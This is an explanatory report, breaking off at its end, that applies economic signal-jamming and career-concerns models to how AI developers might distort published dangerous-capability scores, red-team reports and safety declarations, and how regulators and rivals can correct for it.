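# Signal jamming and evidence of AI danger: how hidden actions by developers distort what regulators and rivals infer

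## What signal jamming is, and where evidence of AI danger comes from

In economics, signal jamming means taking a hidden action to change what other people conclude from a public result. The name comes from *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), which models an established firm that interferes with a newcomer's profits because the newcomer uses them to judge whether the market is worth staying in. The idea applies to artificial intelligence because developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, and outsiders mostly see what the developers choose to publish.

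Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and a regulator has to decide whether to permit it. The regulator worries that the model may be good at breaking into computer networks. The developer tests for this with a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do seriously harmful things. This one has 100 tasks. How many the model solves depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out, through the instructions, tools, computing time and number of attempts they give it. The developer privately tries a dozen set-ups and publishes the result of one, in which the model solved 24 tasks. The regulator suspects that there are other results but never sees them. It has to decide what to infer from the published score, knowing that the developer would like to sell the model.

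The published score is the signal, a public result from which an audience infers something it cannot see (here, the model's real ability). The choice of set-up is the hidden action, because it affects the score and the regulator cannot observe it. Part of the score is also noise, meaning chance variation unrelated to ability, so the same test on another day might give 22 or 27. In the economic models, the signal is often a price. *Duopoly Signal Jamming* (Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano) studies firms that cannot see each other's output and have to learn about demand from market prices that chance also moves.

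Before the score came out, the regulator had a prior belief, say that the model could solve about 40 of the tasks. Its belief after seeing the score is its posterior belief. The surprise is the gap between the score and the prior belief, and the weight on the signal, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of that gap by which the audience moves its belief. If the weight is one half, a regulator that takes the score of 24 at face value sees a surprise of 16 tasks and lowers its estimate by 8, to 32.

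A correcting audience does something cleverer. It knows the sender's incentives, works out the distortion it should expect and subtracts it. If the regulator reckons that a developer in this position publishes a figure about 10 tasks too low, it reads the 24 as a 34. The surprise is then only 6, and its belief settles at 37. In symbols, with *m* for the prior estimate, *s* for the score, *d* for the expected distortion and *w* for the weight:

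posterior estimate = *m* + *w*(*s* − *d* − *m*)

Here *m* is 40, *s* is 24, *d* is −10 (the distortion lowers the score) and *w* is one half.

The figure of 10 needs justification, since the regulator cannot see the method and the developer knows that the regulator is guessing. Economists justify it with the idea of an equilibrium, a state in which each party does its best given what the others do, and everyone's expectations are correct. Here the regulator expects an understatement of 10, and given that expectation, the developer does best by understating by 10. *On the Price of Transparency* (Li and Zhu, 2023) sets out the formal conditions for an equilibrium when the sender knows the truth and hides how it produces its signal. The sender's method must maximise its own payoff given how the receiver will respond, and the receiver's response must be the best one given its belief. That belief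 must follow from the method the sender actually uses, by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence).

The developer understates even though the regulator will correct for it, because honesty would make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the developer published an honest 34, the regulator would read it as a 44 and end up at 42. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2004), in *An experimental test of career concerns*, describe a manager in the same position. Career concerns are incentives that come from wanting to be judged well later, without any contract that rewards results now. Employers expect the manager to work hard to look able, so they discount her results, and she has to put in the effort just to avoid looking less able than she is. Holmström's model, which the paper simplifies for its experiment, gives the amount of effort this takes.

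Li and Zhu also found that, in their models, the sender never gains from keeping its method secret. A sender that announces its method beforehand does at least as well, and sometimes far better, because the receiver no longer has to guess. This result depends on the sender being bound to the method it announced, whereas the developer in the example could announce one set-up and quietly run twelve.

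### Talk, costly acts and jamming

Signal jamming is easy to confuse with cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. A developer's bare statement that its model is safe is cheap talk. Such statements can still carry some information when the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree. In the founding model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), a better-informed sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, such as "moderate", instead of the exact figure.

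MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) lecture notes describe a case in which the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth is. Every equilibrium is then uninformative, meaning that the receiver learns nothing from the sender's message. A developer that wants approval for every model it builds is in this position, so a regulator should learn nothing from its assurances alone.

Costly signalling means taking a visible action that reveals private knowledge because a party without that knowledge would not benefit from taking it. For example, a developer whose private tests show that its model is very poor at network attacks could accept unlimited liability for any attack carried out with the model. The promise would cost this developer little but would ruin one whose tests showed that its model was good at such attacks, so a regulator can learn about the test results from it.

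*Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen, 1997) combines jamming and costly signalling in one model. An incumbent firm knows whether its market is large enough for two firms, and a potential rival has to infer this from the incumbent's revenue. In a large market, the incumbent may hold its revenue down to a middling level that a small market would also produce, which hides the market's size. In a small market, it may cut its revenue further, to a level that only a small market could produce, which proves there is no room for a rival. Rasmusen calls the first jamming and the second signalling, although a casual observer would see a firm sacrificing income in both cases.

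In AI policy, "costly signal" often has a different meaning. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses it for statements or actions whose sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models, which it classes as "tying hands", and large investments in testing facilities, which it classes as sunk costs. A developer can make such a commitment before it knows anything about the model. Because there is a penalty for breaking the commitment, a regulator has reason to believe that the tests will happen, but it can't infer their results.

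Jamming differs from both in that the important act is hidden and, in the basic models, the sender needs no private information. Fudenberg and Tirole assumed that everyone already knows the established firm's characteristics, so it has nothing to reveal about itself, while the newcomer is unsure of its own prospects. In Koch and colleagues' version, the manager knows no more about her own ability than the employers do. Rasmusen points out that his incumbent, who knows the size of the market, differs from the incumbent in the original jamming models, who does not know it either.

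An AI developer could jam in the same state of ignorance. Before running anything, it decides to allow the model very little computing time. It has no idea how capable the model is. It knows only that less time means a lower score. So a developer that was honestly uncertain about its model's danger may have jammed the evidence all the same. (Once it has run a dozen set-ups and picked the result it likes, it does hold private knowledge, and models of selective testing fit the case better.)

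### Shifting a signal and spoiling it

Economists use the word "jamming" for two different effects. A sender can shift a signal by an amount that the audience can work out and subtract, or it can make the signal less informative, which leaves the audience no definite amount to subtract.

Mirman, Samuelson and Schlee (1991), in *Strategic information manipulation in duopolies*, use the term "signal jamming" only for the case where firms cannot see each other's output. In their model, two firms are unsure about demand and learn about it from the market price. When output is hidden, one firm can secretly produce more, which pushes the price down and leads its rival to think that demand is weak. The firm cannot steer its rival's belief this way if output is visible, because the rival allows for the extra production. It can still choose an output at which the price is a better or worse guide to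 demand, but this affects how far beliefs move, not which way.

"Signal jamming" does not always refer to a hidden action. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan's *Predatory Pricing*, a legal and economic study of firms that cut prices to drive out competitors, uses the term for an open price cut that wrecks a newcomer's market test. It calls the secret version "test market predation". Taub (2023), in *Signal-jamming in the frequency domain*, also writes of firms that "obfuscate" a price signal.

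A sender can want a signal to be uninformative even when this deceives nobody. Extra information never hurts someone deciding alone, since they can ignore it, but it can hurt firms that compete with each other. Mirman and colleagues give examples in which better public information leaves the firms worse off, so they give up current profit to make the price less informative.

Bolton and colleagues give a numerical example that shows why signal jamming appeals to an incumbent. A newcomer thinks there is a 0.3 chance of high demand for its product. It would make an operating profit of $50,000 if demand were high and $10,000 if it were low, and the plant costs $30,000. Its expected operating profit is $22,000, less than the cost of the plant, so it stays out unless it learns more. It can run a market test for $5,000. If the test revealed demand reliably, the newcomer would enter only when demand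 was high, which is worth $6,000 on average, so the test would be just worth running. But the incumbent starts an open price war in the test area. The newcomer knows why prices have fallen, but it can't tell how its product would sell in normal conditions, so it stays out, as it would have done without a test.

A developer's incentive to run a clear safety test depends heavily on what the regulator does when it has no usable evidence. If the regulator permits a release unless someone has shown the model to be dangerous, a developer seeking permission gains from a test that nobody can interpret. If the regulator refuses until someone has shown the model to be safe, the same developer wants the clearest reassuring test it can get.

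Hidden actions can make a score less informative as well as shift it. In the example of the score of 24, the regulator might no longer be confident that the developer understated by 10. It might instead think the developer understated by either 0 or 20, with equal probability. The average is still 10, so it still reads the score as 34. But the undistorted score would have been either 24 or 44, and the regulator can't tell which by reasoning about the average developer's incentives. It should therefore put less weight on the score. If the weight falls from one half to one quarter, the regulator's belief ends at 38.5, close to the 40 it started with.

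Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this kind of loss in *Muddled Information*. The people in their model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the action up. Observers see only the action, which reflects both traits. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action, which is the trait observers care about.

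When a developer's hidden action shifts the published number predictably, a regulator that understands the developer's incentives can interpret the number fairly well. Understanding incentives is not enough when the action muddles the evidence. The regulator would then need to see the action itself, for example through a log of every set-up the developer tried, or run its own tests.

### The public signals, their readers and the developer's motives

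Outsiders have six main kinds of evidence about how dangerous a model is, and a developer could distort each of them without being seen.

| Public signal | What outsiders infer from it | Hidden action that could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | How capable the model is at a harmful task | Choosing the tools, instructions and computing time; leaving attempts unpublished |
| Red-team report, an account of what testers playing the attacker got the model to do | How easily the safeguards fail | Choosing which attacks to commission and which findings to report |
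| System card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards | How carefully the developer looked, and what it found | Leaving out tests or awkward results |
| Declared safety threshold, a statement that a model has or has not reached a danger level set in the developer's own policy | Whether the model needs stronger safeguards | Reading the threshold strictly or loosely; delaying the deciding test |
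| Restricted release, with access for selected users only | That the developer thinks wide access unsafe | Limiting access for lack of computing capacity and giving safety as the reason |
| Pause in training or release | That the developer met a danger worth losing money over | Pausing work that had already stalled |

This report refers to three of these practices by name. Selective red-teaming is choosing which adversarial tests to run, or which results to report, to influence what others conclude. A staged precaution is a safety measure chosen partly for what observers will infer from it. A timed announcement is a disclosure that the developer schedules to influence beliefs or a pending decision. Observers can see a staged precaution itself, but the reason for it or how little it cost stays hidden. A pause that costs a developer a year's revenue could be a costly signal, but from outside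 it may look the same as a pause that costs nothing.

Regulators use this evidence to decide whether to permit a release and what rules to write. Rivals use it to judge how far ahead a competitor is and whether to speed up or hold back. Investors look for signs of future revenue and legal risk. Customers want to know whether the product is powerful and whether it will get them into trouble.

A developer may want its AI to look less dangerous because a reassuring result can help it avoid a delayed release, a legal duty or an expensive safeguard that its own policy would otherwise require. Such a result can also calm customers and insurers, and it may keep rivals from noticing the developer's lead and racing to close it.

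A developer could also gain from alarming test results. A model that can break into networks is evidently powerful, and investors and some customers will pay for that. Alarming results might support rules whose fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller competitors, or justify keeping a model closed when others give theirs away. They might discourage a rival from entering a field that looks too risky or too far advanced, and they can earn the developer a reputation for candour. These are possible motives, and they don't show that any developer acted on them.

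The motives also conflict, because everyone reads the same documents. CSET warns that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that officials can misread signals when they lack the context to assess the technology. Frankel and Kartik add that showing an action to more observers can worsen the information of those who were already watching. A developer has more reason to manage an evaluation score when investors and regulators read it than when only a safety team did. The regulator in the example added 10 tasks to the score because it assumed that the developer cared most about getting permission. If the developer was raising money at the time on the strength of its model, the regulator may have needed to subtract tasks from the score.

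## Holmström's model: unseen effort that fools nobody

To correct a score, a regulator needs to estimate how far the developer has moved it. The economist Bengt Holmström showed how to calculate this in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which circulated from 1982 and appeared in a journal in 1999. He studied a manager with career concerns, meaning that good results now will raise her pay later. According to the Nobel Prize (2016) summary of his work, this happens because a company that didn't reward good results with higher future pay would lose the employee to a competitor.

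Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, set out a simple version that lasts two years. The manager's output in the first year is

*y* = *θ* + *a* + *ε*

where *θ* is her talent, *a* is her effort and *ε* is noise. Employers see the output but not the effort. Nobody knows her talent, not even the manager, and everybody starts from the same estimate of it, *m*. Her first-year wage is fixed, because nobody can describe this kind of output in a contract beforehand. In the second year, employers compete for her and pay what they now believe her talent is worth. She makes no effort that year, since there is no later wage to influence.

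### The weight on the signal and the amount of effort

Employers expect the manager to make some amount of effort, *â*. They apply the rule that the regulator used on the score of 24, with expected effort in place of expected distortion:

estimate of talent = *m* + *w*(*y* − *â* − *m*)

The weight *w* depends on how uncertain employers were about talent to begin with and on how noisy the output is. Write *V* for the variance of talent, which is its average squared distance from *m*, and *N* for the variance of the noise. If employers have guessed the effort correctly, the error in their estimate is (1 − *w*)(*θ* − *m*) − *wε*. Talent and noise are independent, so the average squared error is

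(1 − *w*)²*V* + *w*²*N*

With too large a weight, employers react to luck. With too small a weight, they ignore real evidence of talent. The error is smallest when

*w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

and if talent and noise both follow normal distributions (the bell curve), Bayes' rule gives exactly this weight.

The manager's output will be *m* + *a* on average, so employers' estimate of her will average *m* + *w*(*a* − *â*). Each extra unit of effort raises that estimate by *w*, however much effort they expected. If a unit of pay next year is worth *δ* to her today, she increases her effort until one more unit would cost her *δw*. Employers know her costs and that she wants higher pay, so they can work out how much effort she will make. They subtract it and on average pay her *m*, the same as if she had made no effort and they had expected none.

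Holmström compared this to a rat race, since the manager fools nobody but would bias the evaluation against herself by slacking. A later section covers experiments on whether people in her position behave this way. Her effort at least produces something for her employer, while a developer's effort to raise a test score may do nothing except change the score.

### A developer whose motive everybody knows

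The same algebra fits an AI developer, although Holmström did not write about AI and the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose an evaluation measures how dangerous a model is, in points:

*y* = danger + hidden push + noise

The push is whatever the developer secretly does to raise the score, such as giving the model better tools than an attacker would have. Before the test, everybody estimates the danger at 10 points, with a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1. The developer wants its model to look dangerous, perhaps because investors take danger as a sign of power. It gains 1 unit of money for each point in its audience's estimate of the danger, and a push of size *a* costs it *a*²/2.

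The weight on the score is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so each extra point of push earns the developer 0.8. With this cost function, the marginal cost of push is *a*, so the developer pushes until *a* reaches 0.8. The audience works this out and subtracts 0.8 from the score.

Suppose the developer then stops pushing but cannot prove it. It saves 0.8²/2 = 0.32. But the audience still subtracts 0.8 from a score that no longer contains a push, so its estimate falls by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On average, the audience now believes the model is 0.64 points less dangerous than it is, and the developer has lost 0.64 to save 0.32. The table compares the developer's average gain or loss with that of a developer that spends nothing and whose audience expects no push.

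| | Audience expects no push | Audience expects a push of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not push | 0 | −0.64 |
| Developer pushes by 0.8 | +0.32 | −0.32 |

Pushing raises the developer's payoff by 0.32 in either column. An audience that trusted the score would soon be wrong, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where the developer spends effort on a push and gains nothing from it.

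The audience loses no information. If the danger and the noise add up to 12, the push raises the published score to 12.8. The audience subtracts 0.8, sees that the result is 2 points above its prior estimate of 10, and raises its estimate by 1.6 to 11.6. If the developer had not pushed and the audience had known it, the score would have been 12 and the estimate would still have been 11.6. In both cases, the audience's belief is right on average and the posterior variance, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the test, is 0.8.

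If the regulator could watch the developer choose its set-up, the developer would stop pushing and save 0.32, but the regulator would learn exactly what it did before. So in the baseline model the developer should want an inspector, while the regulator needs one only if some assumption of the model fails.

A developer that wants to look safe gains 1 for each point by which the audience lowers its estimate of the model's danger, so it pushes the score down by 0.8 and the audience adds 0.8 back. If the developer stopped, the audience would overestimate the danger by 0.64 points on average.

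Pushing a score down can mean doing less of something useful. Dewatripont and colleagues describe a worker whose employer can't see how much she produces but can see the condition of her machine. She likes work up to a point, and would work that much if nobody inspected the machine. When the employer does inspect it, she works less to keep it in good condition, hoping the employer will credit her skill. Similarly, testers at an AI company might look hard for dangerous abilities when the results stay inside the company, because finding faults helps them fix the model, but look less hard when the company has to publish the score. A regulator could still adjust the score for the weaker search, but the faults the testers missed would remain in the model.

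### When the push fades

In Holmström's full model the manager has a long career, and each year's output makes the market surer of her talent. The market therefore gives less weight to the next year's output, and she has less reason to work. The Nobel Prize summary describes people who work excessively hard at the start of their careers and older people who tend to slack off. Early effort can be excessive because one good year raises the market's estimate of her talent in every year that follows.

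The developer's push shrinks in the same way if the audience repeatedly tests one unchanging model. Suppose the developer cares only about the audience's estimate right after each test. The audience's uncertainty falls from 4 to 0.8 after one test, so the weight on the second score is 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 0.44. The weight falls to 0.31 on the third score and 0.24 on the fourth, and the push shrinks with it. By the fourth test the developer is spending about 0.03 on pushing, less than a tenth of what it spent on the first. The size of each push doesn't depend on earlier scores. *Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) notes that incentives in Holmström's model decline on a fixed path as the market learns.

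Effort does not die away if talent keeps changing, because old results go out of date. Suppose that between one test and the next the danger shifts by a random amount, and write *k* for the variance of that shift divided by the variance of the noise. The weight on the newest score then settles at

*w* = √(*k*²/4 + *k*) − *k*/2

If the shift is as large as the noise, *k* is 1 and the weight settles at about 0.62. The developer would then push by 0.62 every time it published a score. If *k* is 0.1, the weight settles at 0.27.

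AI developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the research organisation Epoch AI's index of general capability for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If a new model's danger is hard to predict from the old one's, the audience never learns enough to ignore the next score, and the developer keeps its reason to try to influence that score.

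But fast change can be predictable. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. An audience can build a steady rise into its prior estimate, so only departures from the trend keep the weight it gives new results high. The index measures general capability, though, which may change more smoothly than a particular danger does. It is reasonable to expect the incentive for hidden effort to persist most for abilities that can appear suddenly from one model to the next.

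### Managers who borrow from next year

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the same trap can lead managers to damage the companies they run. Many economists at the time doubted this, reasoning that managers who care about the share price wouldn't bother to inflate earnings because investors can't be systematically fooled.

In Stein's model, a company's natural earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is noise. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers or by charging prices that will later drive them away. Each extra dollar brought forward costs more than the one before. Investors see only total earnings, which they use to predict future earnings and price the shares.

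Investors know that managers inflate earnings and subtract the amount they expect, so the share price is right. Managers inflate anyway, because if one of them stopped, investors would still subtract the usual amount from her uninflated earnings, and her shares would fall. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everybody would be better off if managers reported natural earnings and investors believed them, but that belief would give managers a reason to inflate.

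Managers in the model stop when the next dollar of extra earnings would cost the company, a year later,

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πw*/*r*)

dollars. Here *r* is the discount rate, *π* is the fraction of her shares that the manager is about to sell, and *w* is the weight investors put on current earnings. Take a discount rate of 10%, a manager who will sell a tenth of her shares, and a weight of one half. She would give up as much as $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now. A manager who was selling nothing would give up no more than $1.10.

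Stein's *π* stands for any pressure to care about today's price, including the threat of a takeover and the need to issue new shares. For an AI developer, it would be high just before a funding round or a regulator's decision. Inflation also depends on *w*. If *w* were 0.1 in the example, the manager would stop at $1.34. Stein therefore expected little inflation of earnings at a young biotechnology company, where investors can learn almost nothing from this year's earnings about a drug that does not yet exist. Investors in a young AI developer may also learn little from its earnings. The developer would then have less reason to inflate them, but more reason to work on whatever investors look at instead, which could well be test scores.

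The evidence in Stein's paper is thin. He describes Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology firms. At first those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's income statement, so Analog had no reason to underfund them to improve its own earnings. A change in accounting rules in 1985 brought the losses into the statement. The subsidiary's new investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and was $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. This fits the model's prediction, but it is one company over a few years, and Stein calls the case only suggestive.

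He also explains why better evidence is hard to get. Managers are least likely to cut investments that accounts record accurately, such as factories, and most likely to cut those that nobody can separate from ordinary costs. By the same logic, a developer under pressure would rather cut the hours its testers spend on each test than the number of tests in its system card, so researchers who counted the tests would find nothing wrong.

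A well-informed market doesn't rule out inflation either. Other researchers had found that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investment, and Michael Jensen, a prominent defender of takeovers, took this to mean that managers had no reason to underinvest. Stein replied that managers who inflate earnings approve only exceptionally profitable projects, so investors are right to bid up the shares when one is announced. Likewise, a regulator whose estimates of danger are right on average can't conclude that developers leave their scores alone, because in Holmström's equilibrium every developer distorts its score and the estimates are still right on average.

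### How the form of the evidence changes the push

Dewatripont and colleagues generalised Holmström's analysis to many kinds of signal. They found that the incentive to work hard equals the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities move together) between talent and the degree to which a result points to high effort. Managers therefore have reason to work hard when effort makes their results look like those of a talented person. Rodina later identified further conditions under which more information about performance or ability strengthens or weakens these incentives.

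Better information can therefore raise or lower the push, depending on what it is about. When employers get a separate sign of talent that effort can't affect, they rely less on output, so the manager works less. But if they learn more about the noise in output, they rely more on output, and she works harder. The table applies both changes to the developer with a push of 0.8.

| Evidence the audience has | Push | Cost to the developer | Posterior variance |
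|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's score alone | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| The developer's score and an equally noisy independent test | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| The developer's score with a quarter of the noise | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

A regulator could get the result in the last row by requiring the developer to run its test four times and publish the average. The regulator would learn more than from one independent test, but the developer would waste more on pushing, and a wrong guess about the push would distort the regulator's estimate more. If the guess were off by one point, the estimate would be off by 0.94 points, compared with 0.44 with the independent test.

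Organizations that compile AI scores seem to prefer gathering independent evidence to subtracting the expected bias from reported scores. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick results to make a model look better. To limit this bias, it runs its own evaluations and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish results regardless of outcome. Epoch is concerned with capability scores, which developers usually want to be high. Danger scores may need correcting in the other direction, but independent tests help in both cases.

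Reporting only whether a result passes a threshold can change effort more sharply. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5, with equal probability, and hard work adds 1 to her grade. The work costs her between one third and two thirds of a unit. If employers see the exact grade, hard work helps her only when her talent is 0, because she can then pass for a student with a talent of 1. That is worth one third of a unit on average, so she doesn't work hard. If the school instead reports only a pass, for a grade of 1 or more, or a fail, hard work lifts a student with a talent of 0 into the same group as those with a talent of 5. That is worth much more, so she works hard.

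If every student works, every student passes, and employers learn nothing about anyone's talent. Knowing exactly how hard the students worked doesn't help, because all three kinds of student have the same result on the report. With exact grades, employers would have known each student's talent.

A developer's declaration that a model is below a danger threshold is a pass-or-fail report of this kind. A developer that expects a result close to the threshold has a strong reason to push it under. If all such developers succeed, a regulator learns little from the declaration, even if it knows their motives. But this example depends on the result being near the threshold. Dewatripont and colleagues also show that when talent and noise are spread out smoothly enough, students have more reason to work if the exact grade is reported than if only a pass or fail is.

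Outsiders may also not know which goals a developer is pursuing. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole studied government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1998) and found that officials have weaker incentives when their agency has several missions, and weaker still when outsiders don't know which ones it is pursuing. For the same reason, a developer that tests for a dozen dangers may gain less from raising any one score than a developer that everybody judges on a single test.

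### Which assumptions matter for AI developers

The assumption of normal distributions matters least. It keeps the arithmetic simple by making the weight the audience puts on a score the same for every score, but the audience can subtract a known amount added by the developer whatever the distributions look like. Dewatripont and colleagues found that much of Holmström's approach still works when only talent, or only the noise, is normally distributed. With real scores, subtraction fails mainly at the limits of the scale. A test of 100 tasks can't give a result below zero, so if a developer pushes several weak models down to zero, nobody can tell them apart by their scores.

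Holmström's model also lets the developer choose any size of push, whereas real choices are often all-or-nothing, such as whether to give an AI model internet access. This restriction changes how much the developer pushes more than it changes the logic. If the developer in the example could only push by 2 points, the push would cost 2 and earn 1.6, so the developer would leave the score alone. If it could only push by 1 point, the push would cost 0.5 and earn 0.8, so the developer would make it, and the audience would know to subtract 1. The timing of the choice is a bigger difficulty, because Holmström's manager chooses her effort before she knows how lucky she will be, whereas a developer that picks the lowest of twelve scores does so after seeing them.

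Two assumptions look much weaker for AI developers. One is that the audience knows the developer's reward. The developer in the example might be pushing up or down by 0.8, and a later section covers the information an audience loses when it can't tell which.

The other is that effort simply adds to the result. Dewatripont and colleagues note that when effort and talent reinforce each other, there can be more than one equilibrium. Even a regulator that knew everything about a developer's incentives might then not know how much pushing to expect. Bonatti and Hörner study a case with a single equilibrium, in which a worker either has the talent for a breakthrough or will never make one. Effort brings the breakthrough sooner for a talented worker and does nothing for anyone else. It therefore changes how fast employers learn, which it never does in Holmström's model. A year without a breakthrough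 is stronger evidence against a worker's talent the harder that worker was trying.

Tests for dangerous abilities often resemble this. No amount of prompting will get a model to carry out a network attack that is beyond it, but a model that is capable of the attack may fail until testers find the right approach. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability. If it does, a thorough search would find the ability 95% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time. When the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability drops to about 5% if the search was thorough, but only to about 47% if it was brief.

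If outsiders can't see how long a developer searched, a developer that wants to look safe and has to report whatever it finds will choose the brief search. Searching longer could only turn up bad news, and the developer would get no credit for the extra searching if it found nothing. Even a regulator that knows the developer's motive and correctly expects a brief search is left at 47%, because it can't subtract anything from the result to find out what a thorough search would have shown.

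## Fudenberg and Tirole's model: distorting what a rival learns

Competitors also study a developer's results, and they often have to choose between carrying on and giving up. In Fudenberg and Tirole's original signal-jamming model, a new firm (the entrant) makes this choice based only on its current profit. As Rasmusen summarises the model, the entrant is unsure of its own fixed cost, which it has to pay however much it sells. Its profit also depends on how hard the incumbent (the firm already in the market) competes, which the entrant can't observe. The incumbent competes harder than it otherwise would, hoping that the entrant will attribute its low profit to its own costs and leave.

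Older theories of predatory pricing had to explain why a rival would believe a threat to keep prices low, since low prices also hurt the firm that sets them. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the incumbent makes no threat. It wants the entrant to blame low profits on the market rather than on predatory pricing.

### The entrant's cutoff

An example with invented numbers shows how the entrant can defend itself. Suppose it expects to earn $10,000 a year if the incumbent competes normally, and it will trade for two years at most. Its uncertainty about its long-run profit is as large as the effect of luck on any one year's result, so it gives the first year's profit a weight of one half when it updates its estimate. It leaves after the first year if it expects to lose money in the second.

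If nobody interferes and the entrant loses $10,000 in its first year, the surprise is −$20,000 and its estimate of future profit falls by half of that, to zero. So it stays if its first-year loss is smaller than $10,000 and leaves if the loss is larger. Now suppose it expects the incumbent to have secretly taken $6,000 off its first-year profit. It adds the $6,000 back before judging itself, so it leaves only if it has lost more than $16,000. With *m* for the profit it originally expected, *w* for the weight on the first year's profit and *a* for the cut it expects, its cutoff is

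cutoff = −*m*(1 − *w*)/*w* − *a*

An entrant that expects a cut of size *a* therefore lowers its cutoff by *a*. If it guesses the cut correctly, the cut doesn't change its decision. An entrant that would have lost $12,000 under normal competition loses $18,000 and still leaves, while one that would have lost $8,000 loses $14,000 and still stays.

The incumbent may still make the price cut for the same reason that Holmström's manager works hard. Suppose luck and the entrant's uncertainty about its long-run profit each have a standard deviation (typical size) of $20,000. The table shows the chance that the entrant leaves.

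| | Entrant expects no cut | Entrant expects a cut of $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent competes normally | 24% | 18% |
| Incumbent makes the cut | 31% | 24% |

Whatever the entrant expects, the cut raises the chance of exit by at least 6 percentage points. If being alone in the second year is worth an extra $100,000 to the incumbent, the incumbent will make the cut whenever it costs less than $6,000. The entrant can work this out and expects the cut, so the two firms end up in the bottom right cell, where exit is as likely as if the incumbent had never interfered.

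The incentive depends on how close the entrant is to quitting. If the entrant had expected to earn $30,000 a year, the same cut would change the chance of exit by only about 1 percentage point, so the incumbent would probably not make it. *Jamming a Rival's Learning* reaches a related conclusion in a model with no hidden actions. A firm has more reason to interfere with a rival's learning when it thinks the rival is less certain, so the rival has reason to appear more certain than it is.

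### Firms that never enter

The cut still costs the entrant $6,000 in its first year. In the example, an entrant expects to earn $10,000 in its first year under normal competition and about $12,000 in its second, allowing for the option to leave if the first year goes badly. It would therefore enter if setting up cost less than $22,000. When it expects the cut, it enters only if setting up costs less than $16,000. The incumbent therefore keeps out every firm whose set-up cost lies between those two figures, even though it drives out no firm that would otherwise have stayed.

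This result depends on the entrant knowing the incumbent's incentives and expecting normal competition in the second year. In Holmström's model, a developer should welcome an inspector, who would let it stop wasting effort. But in this model, an incumbent that let an inspector watch it would save the cost of the cut and face more entrants, so it may prefer to keep its reputation for secret interference.

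An entrant can also fail after correctly adding the $6,000 back to its estimate, because it has still lost the money. If it has only $12,000 in cash and loses $14,000 when it would otherwise have lost $8,000, it may have to close even though it knows the business is sound. Rasmusen describes an older explanation of predation, the "deep purse" theory, that relies entirely on this kind of financial weakness.

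Real entrants may not correct so precisely either. In the laboratory experiment in *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, entrants mistakenly stayed out of the market even when the incumbent hadn't interfered.

### When a low price says something about the incumbent

Rasmusen contrasts Fudenberg and Tirole's model with Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1982 model. In the 1982 model, the rival knows its own position but not the incumbent's costs, and it doesn't want to compete with a low-cost firm. Since a low-cost incumbent would naturally charge less than a high-cost one, a high-cost incumbent may cut its price to pass for a low-cost firm. The rival can see the price, and only the reason for it is hidden.

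Bolton and colleagues describe a firm that would cut its price from $60 to $40 if it found a much cheaper way to produce. It finds no such method but charges $40 anyway. Its rival suspects a bluff but may still leave the market. Suppose the rival would make $10 million by staying if the firm is bluffing, but lose $10 million if the firm really has a cheaper method, and could make $4 million in another business. Even if the rival thinks there is a 60% chance of a bluff, it expects to make only $2 million on average by staying, so it leaves. The firm then has to raise its price to recover what the bluff cost, which may reveal the bluff and bring the rival back.

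A firm with low costs may have to set its price below $40, low enough that a high-cost firm would lose too much by copying it. The rival then learns that the firm's costs are low. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because different kinds of firm behave differently and observers can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, the different kinds behave alike and observers learn nothing.

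Roberts (1986), in *A Signaling Model of Predatory Pricing*, applied the idea to an incumbent that knows more than its rival about demand. When demand is weak, the incumbent sets a price below the monopoly level and the rival leaves. Roberts found that in the separating equilibria, no more firms leave than would with full information, and those that stay don't reduce their output. The predation still does harm, because firms that expect it may not enter.

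The pattern in the earlier example can arise in two ways. Fudenberg and Tirole's entrant guesses the hidden price cut and subtracts it, while Roberts's rival learns about demand from a price that only a firm facing weak demand would set. In both cases, an investigator who looked only for firms that a predator had driven out would miss most of the harm.

### An incumbent that knows the size of the market

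In Rasmusen's own model, the incumbent either hides a large market or proves that a small one is small, depending on the value of being alone in the market and the rival's initial estimate of the chance that the market is small.

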